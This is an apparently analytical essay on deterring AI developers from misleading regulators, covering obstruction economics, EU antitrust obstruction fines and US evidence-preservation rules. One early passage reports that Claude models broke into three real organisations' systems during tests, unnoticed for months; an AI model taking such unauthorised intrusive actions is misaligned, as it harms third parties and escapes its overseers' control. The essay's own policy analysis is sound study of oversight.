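# Deterring AI developers from misleading regulators during investigations

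## When misleading an investigator pays

Obstruction is conduct that hinders an official investigation, such as lying to investigators, destroying records or blocking access. Most legal systems treat it as a separate offence from the wrong being investigated. Antitrust authorities, environmental agencies and drug inspectors have dealt with it for decades. AI regulators are new to it and start at a disadvantage, because almost everything they might want to know about a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) is stored on that developer's own computers.

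Suppose the European Commission's AI Office suspects that a model it supervises is more dangerous than the developer has reported. Its officials need to know which version they are looking at, since a developer may keep several, with and without safeguards. They also need to know how the company trained the model, what the company's own tests found and, if something has gone wrong, what happened. The company is the first source on each point and often the only one. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the frontier labs hold the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that checking safety claims falls largely to the companies themselves, or to outside evaluators under contract to test the finished product.

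Those outside evaluators also take a good deal on trust. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave it access to two versions of the model over an online interface, a setup guide and written answers to a questionnaire, and required approval of METR's post before publication. A tester using such an interface sends and receives text, and cannot tell from that alone which model produced the replies. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" had raised METR's confidence that its results for an earlier model, GPT-5, were not misleading. That seems reasonable with a cooperative developer, but it means the assurance depended partly on the developer's word.

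Even the developer may not know that an incident has happened. In 2026 several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests. *Governance First*, by the law firm Frantz Ward, reports that the earliest break-in happened in April, but Anthropic found out only in late July, when it reviewed 141,000 test sessions. Two of the three organisations learned of the break-ins from Anthropic. If a regulator had asked in June whether any had happened, Anthropic's staff would have given a wrong answer that they believed was true.

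### Four kinds of misleading conduct

An answer misleads if it is false, or if it is true but so incomplete that it leaves a false impression. A company can also keep information from investigators without answering, by getting rid of records or never making them. The law treats these four kinds of conduct very differently.

Of the ways to mislead an investigator, a false statement is the easiest to punish, because it commits the speaker to a claim that other evidence may contradict. The law professor Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, gives the example of Martha Stewart, the American businesswoman whom a jury convicted in 2004 of lying to investigators about a share sale. Phone logs and a broker's worksheet were the most damaging evidence. Sanchirico also points out that lying well is hard, because the liar has to find the witnesses and check records such as train timetables before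 the investigator does.

A developer can mislead an investigator without saying anything false, by selectively omitting information. AI testing offers many opportunities to do this because a model's score depends on the "harness", the software around the model that gives it tools and lets it act. OpenAI warns, in guidance on third-party evaluations, that a standardised harness can understate a model's abilities if it lacks features that help with the task. A developer could therefore give investigators a genuine test score and leave out the higher score from a better setup.

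Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the failed energy company Enron, made the destruction of records notorious. When Andersen learned of a federal inquiry in 2001, its staff shredded paper on site, shipped more to the main office for shredding and deleted tens of thousands of e-mails and other files, at least three times the usual rate by the government's account. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction in 2002, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury too broadly. A firm that destroys documents with a particular investigation in view risks prosecution, whereas one that does so as routine housekeeping usually risks nothing, even if the lost papers later turn out to be crucial evidence. This is why "document retention" policies whose main purpose is disposal are popular. Sanchirico cites the chip company Rambus, which, according to an opponent's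 lawyer, held an annual "shred day" with burlap sacks and, at least once, pizza, beer and champagne.

A company can also keep evidence from investigators without lying or deleting anything, by never creating the record. The railway company Union Pacific, facing lawsuits over accidents at crossings, told its claims investigators that extensive documentation of evidence served no useful purpose. The technology industry already has a similar incentive. After juries found against Meta in two cases about harm to young users, partly because of internal records, The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* warned that AI companies might limit what they study, document or share. This incentive is limited by companies' need for records in their own work. A team without notes forgets what it decided, and engineers can hardly train a large model without logs,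 so those will probably exist. But a company can build and sell a model without ever testing it for a dangerous ability.

A broader classification comes from Ezell and Bucknall (2025), in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, who draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries. They sort the practices by the stage at which a company interferes with information about risk:

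- Information generation: influencing what research anyone does, and how.
- Information visibility: controlling what people inside and outside the company get to see.
- Perceived credibility: shaping how others interpret the evidence and how far they trust it.
- Acknowledgment: avoiding or limiting any recognition that the risk exists.

*INDRA* (2026), a paper on a search tool for industry archives, traces how chemical manufacturers tried to suppress evidence that the weedkiller paraquat causes Parkinson's disease, which is an example of visibility. An example of credibility is the "College of Tobacco Knowledge", where the American cigarette industry's lobby trained employees and allies to spread its message. The paper found 2,936 documents that mention it.

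Omission and destruction both reduce visibility, and failing to test falls under generation. False statements can occur at any stage. Much of the rest of the scheme covers conduct that isn't obstruction, such as a company lawfully training its allies to defend it. The scheme is therefore more useful to legislators than to investigators. Ezell and Bucknall offer legislators seven kinds of remedy: better scientific oversight, changes to liability and immunity rules, risk assessment by outsiders, limits on confidentiality, protection for people who report risks, wider legal privileges and compulsory experiments. Compulsory experiments directly address the failure to test. Wider privileges could also encourage testing, if they let a company study a danger without having to give the results to its opponents in court.

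### The deterrence condition

Consider a company that has broken a rule and now faces an investigator's questions. If it answers honestly, it pays a fine F with probability p. (The probability is below one because even a full set of facts may not convince a court.) If it misleads, the authorities find out with probability q, and it then pays F plus an obstruction penalty O. A company that cares only about expected cost will mislead when

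q(F + O) < pF.

Deterrence therefore requires q to be greater than pF/(F + O). Suppose the fine is 100 and p is 0.8, so that honesty costs 80 on average. If the obstruction penalty is 10, misleading costs 110 when it fails, and the authorities must catch more than about 73 per cent of attempts to deter it. If the penalty is 100, they must catch more than 40 per cent.

| Fine F | Obstruction penalty O | Expected cost of honesty | Detection probability q needed to deter |
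|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 10 | 80 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 300 | 80 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 800 | 0.73 |

Without a separate penalty for misleading investigators, doing so pays whenever it reduces the chance of a fine, even slightly. The penalty, O, must be very large when detection is unlikely. If investigators detect one deception in ten, O must exceed seven times the underlying fine.

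As the last row shows, a legislature that multiplies the fine for the violation by ten but leaves the obstruction penalty alone makes its investigators' job harder. Take a company that expects a deception to fail half the time, with O at 100. When F is 100, misleading costs it 100 on average against 80 for honesty, so it tells the truth. When F is 1,000, misleading costs 550 against 800, so it lies. The required q depends on the ratio between the two penalties. If O always equals F, q stays at 0.40 however large the fines become. Statutory ceilings, such as those in the EU's AI Act, limit how high a regulator can set either penalty.

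### Why higher fines breed concealment

In 1968 Gary Becker argued that an efficient state should catch few offenders and fine them heavily, because a fine only transfers money while detection uses up investigators' time. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, found that the highest possible fine is not always the best one when offenders can spend money to reduce their chances of being caught. Sanchirico illustrates the mechanism with a fine of $100,000. Cutting the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to the offender. If the fine doubles, the same cut is worth $2,000, so it makes sense for the offender to spend more on lawyers, shredding and rehearsed stories.

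Higher fines still make a violation less attractive, even to a company that plans to hide it, because hiding costs money and sometimes fails. Companies that break the rule anyway account for the extra concealment. Tim Stanley, in a paper on concealment by criminals, notes that concealment can lower the expected sanction and raise what the state must spend to keep detection at any given level.

Raising O discourages cover-ups, as the arithmetic above suggests, but Sanchirico objects that it also gives anyone who still covers up more reason to hide having done so, for instance by inventing an innocent explanation for the missing files. In terms of the condition, a higher O leads the company to spend more on lowering q. A further penalty for this second layer of concealment would encourage a third layer, and so on without end. For penalties alone to work, each layer would have to carry a heavier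 penalty than the one beneath it, and no court could reliably tell the layers apart.

Sanchirico would rather design investigations so that time and money spent on concealment achieve less. For example, interrogators can keep their own notes while denying the witness any, and prosecutors can offer deals that give employees a reason to keep private copies of documents the firm wants shredded. These measures raise q without creating a new penalty to evade. It is hard to say how much weight the regress deserves, because that depends on how much time and money a company needs to lower q, and Sanchirico admits that systematic evidence on the cost of concealment is scarce. Sanchirico proposes relying on penalties less for obstruction than for theft, not abolishing them.

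### Paying less for owning up

Another approach gives the company a reason to report its own violation. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) compares a certain, reduced penalty r for violators who report themselves with the uncertain penalty for those who stay silent. A violator reports if r is no greater than the expected penalty for silence. If r equals that expected penalty, violators face the same expected penalty as before, so deterrence does not weaken, but the state no longer has to investigate those who report. Risk-averse violators also benefit because they prefer a certain penalty to an uncertain one.

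The model assumes that an examination always reveals the truth. If a company can mislead the examiner, the discount for confessing must be larger. In the running example, with an obstruction penalty O of 10 and a 30 per cent chance of discovery, misleading costs only 33 on average, so a company would reject an offer to settle for 80. The regulator has to lower the settlement to 33. If O rises to 100, misleading costs 60 on average, and the regulator can raise the settlement to 60. A higher obstruction penalty therefore allows a smaller discount, which is an argument for using both.

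Sanchirico raises two difficulties with reducing penalties for companies that confess. First, companies differ in how well they can hide violations, and the regulator cannot tell them apart, so a discount large enough to tempt a skilful concealer is far too generous to a clumsy one. Second, if confessing to a small violation slows or ends an investigation, a company may do so to keep a larger one hidden. Sanchirico suggests this as one explanation for why the violations that companies disclosed under the US Environmental Protection Agency's self-reporting programme were disproportionately minor.

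### Where the model falls short

The employees who answer an investigator's questions have different interests from the company. An employee whose career depends on a product launch may lie even when the truth would be better for the firm, since shareholders will pay the fine. Employees also sometimes undermine a company's deception. Sanchirico describes a middle manager who tells subordinates to shred documents but secretly keeps selected ones in case they are worth something to a prosecutor. Each person who knows about a deception raises q, and protection for whistleblowers raises it further. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends a ban on retaliation modelled on American financial law. It also cautions that very high sanctions with matching rewards could backfire, because companies might cite a generous whistleblower scheme as a reason to resist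 audits.

Reputational damage can add to both O and F. The California report describes the damage to the tobacco companies' reputation, once lawsuits had brought the facts out, as irreversible. But some of that harm comes from the facts themselves and would have followed an honest admission too. That part belongs in F, where it makes lying more tempting. A developer that expects to lose its customers if a dangerous test result comes out has much the same incentive to lie as one facing an enormous fine.

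Shareholder lawsuits also increase what a company stands to lose if a deception fails, and they bring in people with their own reasons to look for one. The law firm Cooley (2026) says the new AI statutes will generate a detailed compliance record, which anyone can then compare with the company's pitch decks and marketing. A mismatch exposes the company to liability under the AI statute and also under securities, fraud or consumer law. Cooley cites a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, and the growth rate it gives implies there were seven in 2023.

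The model also assumes that the company knows the truth. In June 2026 Anthropic did not know it, so no penalty for lying would have changed its answer, but a duty to look for the truth might have.

### Three legal tools

Penalties for false or incomplete answers raise O. They work best against statements, for the simple reason that a statement leaves something to check.

A preservation duty addresses the destruction of evidence by requiring a company to stop deleting relevant records once it expects an investigation or lawsuit. The company can then no longer excuse a gap in its files as routine deletion, and the gap itself becomes suspicious. Courts may also respond to spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep, by allowing an adverse inference, which lets the jury assume the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. This is a weaker deterrent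 than it sounds because, as Sanchirico observes, it only makes the original penalty more likely. The worst outcome for the company is still F, the same as if it had kept the files and lost, as in the first row of the table, where O is zero.

Inspections raise q. Unannounced inspections also leave little time to shred documents, which makes last-minute concealment less productive, as Sanchirico recommends.

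Preservation and inspection do little about tests that a developer never ran, because there are no records to preserve or find. The law has to require developers to create those records. The EU's AI Act partly does this through a duty to document and report serious incidents, and OpenAI reported one of its 2026 cases to the AI Office, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important limits in the duty.

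## European antitrust raids: broken seals, deleted messages and false answers

The EU's antitrust statute, Regulation 1/2003, has governed the European Commission's investigations of cartels and abuses of market power since May 2004. It combines penalties, a duty to preserve evidence and inspections, and the EU later modelled the AI Office's inspection powers on it. The Commission publishes its reasons when it fines a company for obstruction, which provides a fairly detailed record of how companies have tried to mislead it and how much they were fined.

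### How an inspection works

Under the regulation (EUR-Lex, 2009), an inspection starts with a formal decision in which the Commission must state what it is investigating, when the inspection begins, the penalties for obstruction and the company's right to go to court. The company must submit to the inspection. If it refuses, the national authorities must help the inspectors get in, with the police if necessary. In countries where this requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the decision is authentic and that the proposed force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot question the need for the inspection or demand the Commission's file.

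The officials arrive unannounced, which is why lawyers call these visits dawn raids. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2024), they hand over a certified copy of the decision and can occupy whichever offices they choose without waiting for the company's lawyers, though they may allow a short delay before they start reading. They can enter premises, examine and copy business records on any medium, seal rooms or files, and ask staff for explanations. They may search cloud services, servers, laptops and phones, including an employee's own phone if the employee uses it for work and has it on the premises. Their forensic software copies a device's data, including deleted files it can recover, and they search the copy.

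The company has a duty of active cooperation, so its IT staff may have to run commands for the inspectors, block user accounts, disconnect computers from the network and provide administrator rights. The inspectors can ask for log files showing how the staff carried out these requests, so they can check the work themselves. If they run out of time, they can take a copy of the remaining data to Brussels in a sealed envelope and invite the company to watch them open it.

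Once a company receives the inspection decision, it must take all appropriate measures to preserve its evidence and tell its staff to do the same. This duty continues after the inspectors leave. Deleting a business record can count as obstruction even if the deletion was negligent.

Inspectors may put oral questions to any member of staff, including people with no authority to speak for the company. The company then has a set period to correct or complete answers from staff without that authority. The Commission can fine the company if it does not fix a wrong or incomplete answer. This makes it harder for a company to blame a false answer on a junior employee.

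For all these breaches the maximum fine is 1 per cent of the company's total turnover in the previous year, against 10 per cent for the antitrust violation itself. The same ceiling applies to written questions. If the Commission sends a simple request, it can punish a false or misleading reply but not a failure to reply. If it asks by formal decision, it can also punish an incomplete or late reply, and it can add a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until the company complies. After 73 days those payments can exceed the 1 per cent ceiling. Daily penalties are effective against open refusal, but not against a lie that the Commission hasn't noticed.

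Some deception escapes these fines. The Commission can interview people outside an inspection only if they consent, and the regulation does not list lying in such an interview as punishable conduct. Procedural fines also have a three-year time limit, which normally runs from the day of the breach, so a company whose false answer goes unquestioned for that long can no longer be fined for it. The fines apply only to companies, so an employee who deletes a file to protect their career faces no fine under the regulation.

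### Deleted messages at International Flavors & Fragrances

In March 2023 European Commission inspectors spent four days at the French premises of International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), an American maker of scents and flavourings, looking for evidence of a cartel in consumer fragrances. According to the Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 24 June 2024* (2024), a senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages with a competitor from his work phone after learning that the inspectors had named him as a target. IFF then handed over the phone without mentioning the deletion.

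When the inspectors examined the phone, they saw evidence that data had disappeared after IFF received the inspection decision, and they were able to recover it, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024). IFF admitted the deletion on the spot. The Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer* (2024), written by the official who checks that companies get a fair procedure, adds that IFF helped restore the messages from a backup system.

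The Commission considered that none of this undid the offence of producing incomplete records. It treated the breach as very serious because the deletion was deliberate, the employee was senior and the messages were relevant to the investigation. It first set the fine at 0.30 per cent of IFF's 2023 turnover of €10.615 billion, or about €31.8 million, then halved it because IFF had admitted the facts at once, helped to restore the data, acknowledged liability and agreed to a maximum fine. IFF paid €15.9 million, compared with a ceiling of about €106 million.

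The law firm Steptoe's *High cost of obstruction and benefits of cooperation* notes that companies that settle cartel cases get a reduction of at most 10 per cent, so a halved fine is generous. The Commission did benefit, since it had the messages and finished the case about fifteen weeks after opening formal proceedings. But IFF earned the whole discount after inspectors had caught the deletion. The Commission decides case by case whether to offer this procedure, so a company that discovers a deletion before the inspectors do cannot count on a better deal for volunteering it. In terms of the deterrence condition, the discount lowers O for every company that plans to confess once caught, which makes deletion a little more attractive to companies that expect the discount.

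National authorities had already imposed fines for the same conduct. Steptoe mentions a Dutch fine of €1.8 million in 2019, after a 20 per cent discount for cooperation, and Polish fines of about €2.6 million in 2023 on two companies that deleted WhatsApp messages during an inspection into coffee machine pricing.

### Broken seals and a diverted mailbox

A case against the German energy company E.ON Energie established how strictly the courts treat tampering with seals. In May 2006 inspectors at the company in Munich left documents in a locked room overnight and put a sticker seal on the door. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the word "void" appears on these seals if someone removes them, and 20 other keys to the room were later found to be in circulation. The next day the seal showed signs of tampering. E.ON offered innocent explanations, including the effect of a cleaning product.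 In 2008 the European Commission fined it €38 million, or 0.14 per cent of turnover, without showing that anyone had entered the room or taken anything.

E.ON fought the fine for almost five years. The General Court, the EU's lower court, held that negligence was enough to justify a fine, since the company should have taken all necessary measures to protect the seal. In June 2012 an Advocate General, who gives the Court of Justice a non-binding opinion before it rules, partly sided with E.ON, saying the lower court had not properly examined whether the fine was proportionate (Agence Europe, *Broken seal*, 2012). The Court of Justice nevertheless dismissed the appeal that November (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment in Case C-89/11 P E.ON Energie AG v Commission*, 2012). Redondo explains on a King's College London blog that the Court regarded a broken seal as serious whether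 or not anyone opened the door, because the seal protects the integrity of the evidence behind it.

The Commission fined E.ON because nobody can be sure that a room's contents are intact after its seal has been broken. It did not have to prove that documents were missing. If it did, the more thoroughly a company removed documents, the harder the case would be to prove. The rule may still seem harsh on a company whose cleaner broke the seal through carelessness.

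In 2011, Suez Environnement and its subsidiary Lyonnaise des Eaux, a French water company, paid a smaller fine of €8 million, or 0.065 per cent of turnover, for a broken seal. The companies had cooperated immediately and admitted that an employee broke it.

A year later, inspectors encountered the electronic equivalent of a broken seal at the Czech energy group Energetický a průmyslový holding (EPH). They had asked EPH to block certain e-mail accounts so that only the inspectors could read them. They then found that someone had regained access to one blocked account and that staff had diverted incoming messages away from another. The Commission fined EPH and a related company €2.5 million. This was one of its smallest procedural fines, but at 0.25 per cent of turnover it was proportionally heavier than E.ON's. The case is a better guide than a broken door seal to how a technology company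 might interfere with an inspection, because the inspectors relied on the company's IT staff to carry out an instruction and discovered the breach only by going back to check.

### False answers in merger reviews

Two large companies that plan to merge must notify the Commission and answer its questions before it decides whether to allow the deal. Under EU merger law, fines for incorrect or misleading information have the same ceiling of 1 per cent of turnover. The Commission can also revoke an approval based on incorrect information for which one of the companies was responsible.

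Facebook told the Commission in 2014, while seeking approval to buy the messaging service WhatsApp, that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. It repeated this in reply to a written question. Two years later WhatsApp announced new terms of service under which it could link users' phone numbers with their Facebook profiles. The Commission concluded that such matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million, about 0.44 per cent of the company's 2016 revenue, for two infringements, one in the merger notification and one in the reply.

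The approval stood. The Commission explained that its decision had rested on several grounds besides account matching, and that officials had in any case considered what would happen if Facebook did match the accounts. According to the Commission, then, the false answer didn't change the result, but Facebook could hardly have known that in 2014. The price of the deal was about $19 billion, and a fine of less than 1 per cent of that would be a small amount to pay to avoid a long investigation or conditions on the use of WhatsApp's data.

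In January 2017, when General Electric sought approval to buy LM Wind, a maker of turbine blades, it falsely told the European Commission that it was not developing any offshore wind turbine more powerful than its existing six-megawatt model. A third party informed the Commission that General Electric was offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine. The company withdrew its notification and submitted a corrected version 11 days later. The Commission approved the deal in March using the corrected facts, so it had no reason to reopen the approval. In 2019 it fined General Electric €52 million, about 0.05 per cent of turnover. The Commission had also needed to know about the turbine because it was assessing a merger between General Electric's competitors Siemens and Gamesa.

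Sigma-Aldrich, an American supplier of laboratory chemicals, misled the Commission about what it would have to sell when the German company Merck bought it. The Commission approved the takeover in 2015 on condition that part of Sigma-Aldrich's business was sold to a competitor. Sigma-Aldrich gave incorrect or misleading information about iCap, a research project closely linked to that part. In 2021 the Commission fined it €7.5 million for three infringements but left the approval in place. The fine equals about 0.36 per cent of Sigma-Aldrich's sales in 2014, its last full year before it became a subsidiary and stopped publishing comparable accounts.

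| Company and year of fine | Conduct | Fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| E.ON, 2008 | Broken seal | €38 million | 0.14% |
| Suez and Lyonnaise des Eaux, 2011 | Broken seal | €8 million | 0.065% |
| EPH and related company, 2012 | Unblocked and diverted e-mail | €2.5 million | 0.25% |
| Facebook, 2017 | False answers in a merger review | €110 million | about 0.44% |
| General Electric, 2019 | False answer in a merger review | €52 million | about 0.05% |
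| Sigma-Aldrich, 2021 | False answers in a merger review | €7.5 million | about 0.36% of 2014 sales |
| IFF, 2024 | Deleted messages | €15.9 million | 0.15% |

The Commission did not revoke its merger approval in any of these three cases, although companies would fear losing approval far more than any of these fines. Unwinding a completed merger is slow and harms customers and employees who did nothing wrong, and it is hard to call an approval unsound if the Commission would have made the same decision without the lie. The threat is probably more credible before the merger is complete, when officials can still refuse or delay it.

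Companies have less to fear from giving false written answers in ordinary antitrust cases, because fines for them have been rare. In September 2025 the Commission fined Eurofield, a French synthetic turf company, and its former parent about €172,000 for an incomplete reply. In *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report*, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb nonetheless describes the Commission as "less ready to overlook procedural missteps".

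### Do the fines deter?

In explaining its fine on IFF, the Commission said it wanted to ensure that companies do not gain by risking a procedural fine to avoid a larger one for the violation itself. According to Redondo, the Court of Justice reasoned the same way in E.ON's case, holding that procedural fines must be high enough to deter a company from breaking a seal and removing evidence to escape a fine of up to 10 per cent.

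The figures make that hard to believe. With F at 10 per cent of turnover, O at its ceiling of 1 per cent and p at 0.8 as before, the Commission must catch about 73 per cent of deceptions. With O at 0.15 per cent, the share that IFF paid, it must catch 79 per cent. The difference is small because F is much larger than either value of O. For a milder violation, the choice of O matters much more. If F is 2 per cent of turnover, raising O from 0.15 to 1 per cent lowers the required detection rate from 74 to 53 per cent. Even the maximum fine of 1 per cent therefore adds little deterrence for the companies with the most to hide.

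In some cartel cases, including those on industrial bags, bitumen and professional videotapes, the European Commission has instead added a surcharge to the main fine. In the videotapes case, Sony's fine rose by 30 per cent because one employee refused to answer questions and another shredded documents during the inspection. A surcharge has the advantage of growing with F, so at 30 per cent the required detection rate is 62 per cent however serious the cartel. The drawback is that, unlike a separate fine such as IFF's, a surcharge applies only if the Commission proves the cartel, which successful shredding makes less likely.

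Nobody knows the actual detection rate. EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024) gives a total of 225 enforcement decisions between May 2004 and August 2024. Over the same two decades the Commission's account of its own record names four separate fines for obstructing inspections. Either companies rarely obstruct, or inspectors rarely notice, and the figures fit both. (The comparison is rough anyway, since many inspections end without a decision and some decisions involve no inspection.)

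The known cases are also a biased sample, because they include only deceptions that failed. They therefore don't show that people who obstruct investigations are usually clumsy. The IFF employee deleted messages after the inspectors arrived, from a phone they were about to examine, and a backup existed. E.ON's seal was designed to reveal tampering. An announcement by Facebook's own subsidiary exposed Facebook, and a third party who had heard about the turbine exposed General Electric. An employee who deleted the same messages a month before the raid, or who used a second phone and left it at home, would not appear in the table.

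A 2013 study of share prices by the economists Luca Aguzzoni, Gregor Langus and Massimo Motta found that a surprise inspection reduced a company's market value by roughly two to three per cent on average. For a large company, that is often more than a procedural fine. But investors react to the suspicion of a cartel, so the company suffers this loss whether or not its employees then tell the truth. The study therefore provides little evidence about obstruction, except that some of the damage is done by the time inspectors arrive and honesty will not undo it.

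The IFF case supports investing in detection. The forensic team discovered the deletion and recovered the messages, so the employee gained nothing by deleting them. If deletion usually fails in this way, a low fine matters less. But the team could recover the messages because they still existed somewhere, and inspectors cannot rely on that where a company controls the backups and has had time to prepare.

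### Compelled confessions

The Commission can force a company to supply facts and documents, even if it will use them to prove the company's guilt. But the company need not give answers that amount to admitting a violation, because the Commission has the burden of proving it. The Court of Justice set this limit in 1989, in a case that Orkem, a French chemical company, brought against the Commission during an investigation of price-fixing in thermoplastics.

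The Court applied the rule question by question. The Commission could ask for factual information about producers' meetings and who attended them, but it could not make Orkem explain the purpose of its steps on prices or describe any concerted measures to support price increases, because a truthful answer would have been a confession. Since then, investigators have had to ask about dates, people and documents and decide for themselves whether the answers show an infringement.

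Critics argue that companies facing fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover should have a full right to silence, as a criminal defendant would. The regulation says the fines are not criminal, but that label doesn't settle the matter. The EU courts have held that a complete right to silence would hinder investigations more than a fair defence requires. This seems right, because the suspect holds most of the evidence in antitrust cases. The Orkem limit lets a company refuse only questions that would require it to admit an infringement, and it doesn't permit misleading answers. It may even reduce lying a little, since a guilty company that can lawfully refuse such a question has less need to invent an answer.

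Individuals have a stronger right to silence than companies. In a 2021 case about insider dealing in Italy, the Court of Justice held that a person may stay silent if their answers could establish their liability for an offence with penalties of a criminal nature. Any new power to compel employees to testify in antitrust cases would have to take account of that right.

### Privilege and privacy

Legal professional privilege lets companies withhold certain communications with their lawyers from investigators. The Court of Justice has recognised it in Commission investigations since 1982, but only for advice from independent lawyers that is connected with the company's defence. In 2010, the court refused to extend the protection to in-house lawyers in a case brought by the chemical company Akzo Nobel, because it considered employees too dependent on their company to be independent.

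Companies object that the lack of privilege for in-house lawyers discourages them from asking those lawyers to look for violations, because the resulting memo could become evidence. This is a real drawback, and it resembles companies' reluctance to run safety tests whose results might later hurt them. But privilege would let a company shield awkward documents by routing them through its legal department. According to the European Commission, a company can review the files that inspectors have selected and claim privilege over individual documents before they enter the case file.

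Privacy objections have grown as inspectors have moved from searching filing cabinets to searching phones, which hold medical appointments and family photographs alongside business messages. The Commission promises to use personal data only for antitrust enforcement, to handle sensitive data such as health information in a separate process if the company points it out, and to wipe its own forensic equipment before leaving. To search a private home, inspectors need a judge's permission in advance and a reasonable suspicion that relevant records are there. They may search the home and copy records, but the inspection power does not allow them to seal anything or question people there.

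A more basic complaint is that the Commission authorises its own searches of business premises. In a 2015 case about the German railway company Deutsche Bahn, the Court of Justice accepted this because courts can review the inspection afterwards. The Court still annulled two inspection decisions because officials had been told before the first raid about a separate suspicion that the decision did not cover. Mondaq's *The fundamental importance of gathering sufficient evidence* reports that the Court went further in a 2023 case about French supermarkets, annulling an inspection decision completely because the Commission had not properly recorded the supplier interviews it used to establish its suspicions. Later review is therefore a real check on the Commission, and it requires the investigator as well as the company to keep proper records.

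### Reforming Regulation 1/2003

The Commission wants new powers because much of the evidence is no longer in the building. In a July 2025 call for evidence, the European Commission (2025) set out three options, which it could combine:

- A separate power to order companies to preserve digital and physical information.
- Inspections that do not depend on entering premises and that cover all business records wherever the company stores them.
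- A power to summon people and question them.

A preservation order would impose the duty to preserve evidence before any raid. It would also warn the recipient, so the Commission would probably use it where the target already knows about the investigation or where the recipient is a third party with no reason to hide anything. It would not have stopped the IFF employee, who deleted the messages despite already having a duty to preserve them.

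Inspectors can currently search an employee's private phone only if it is on the premises, and they must enter a site to use their inspection power even when the files are in a data centre elsewhere. Remote inspections could let them copy records from a cloud service before staff learned of the investigation and had a chance to delete them. It is uncertain how quickly inspectors could do this without the company's help. Witnesses can also decline to talk, and compulsory interviews would fix this, provided that the new law also punished false answers.

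The law firm Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026) describes a consultation summary covering 73 companies, law firms, associations and others. Supporters of preservation orders expected greater legal certainty and more efficient investigations, while companies feared extra IT costs. Respondents raised concerns about trade secrets and data protection in remote inspections, and wanted legal representation and protection against self-incrimination in any compulsory interview. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, found that respondents wanted clearer expectations about preservation and tighter limits on the scope of searches. The cost objection has some force against an order to keep everything, but much less against one that names particular accounts and dates.

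The Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026. In February Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, was still saying that the analysis of options would last until September, according to Bonini (2026), in *Competition*. As of early December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have published a proposal, so it is unclear which of the three powers it will seek and whether it will ask for a higher ceiling on procedural fines. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported a timetable in which the European Parliament would give its opinion late in 2026 and the member states would reach agreement from 2027. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *The European Commission Focuses on Speed and Efficiency* (2025), expected any changes to take several years to come into force.

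## Lost records in court: Google's chats and OpenAI's training data

In the United States, a company must preserve evidence once it knows, or should know, that its records may matter in a lawsuit, even if nobody has filed the suit yet. Judges have applied this duty to Google's internal chats and are now deciding how it applies to OpenAI's chat logs and training data. The OpenAI cases are private suits by news publishers and authors, but an AI regulator running an investigation would face many of the same difficulties, including the volume of data, users' privacy and proving why a company deleted something.

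### What a court can do about lost records

A company normally meets this duty with a "litigation hold", pausing automatic deletion and telling staff to keep anything relevant. If it loses electronic records anyway, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the court's response. According to *Amended Rule 37(e)*, an article in the law journal *Judicature*, the rule applies only if the company should have kept the records for a lawsuit, lost them because it did not take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace them.

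If the loss harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as making the company pay the other side's costs. The judge may impose harsher measures only after finding that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the information. The judge may then presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against the company.

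Before the intent requirement took effect in December 2015, federal courts in different regions applied different standards, and the appeals court covering New York allowed an adverse inference against a party that had merely been negligent. In commentary reproduced on the blog e-Discovery Team, the drafters worried that companies were spending too much on preservation for fear of severe sanctions. Allman (2024) describes the result as a uniform standard that demands "specific intent". A company that loses crucial records through carelessness, even gross carelessness, no longer risks an adverse inference. EU law is stricter here, since negligence was enough for the European Commission to fine E.ON over its broken seal.

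A direct court order makes sanctions much easier to obtain. Under another part of the rule, 37(b), a judge can treat disputed facts as proven against a party that disobeys an order, or bar it from using certain evidence. The judge doesn't have to find that the party intended to deprive the other side of information. Courts in New York consider why the party disobeyed, for how long, whether it was warned and whether a milder sanction would work. A party that fears deletion therefore has good reason to ask for an explicit order, even when the other side already has a duty to preserve records.

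### Google's 24-hour chats

Google's internal chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned the "history" setting on. When Epic Games, a video game company, and then a group of US states sued over Google's Play app store, Google left this automatic deletion on. Sidley's *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation* explains that the company let employees choose which chats to keep. According to Winston & Strawn's *Ephemeral Messaging and Permanent Consequences*, Google did not check whether they were keeping any.

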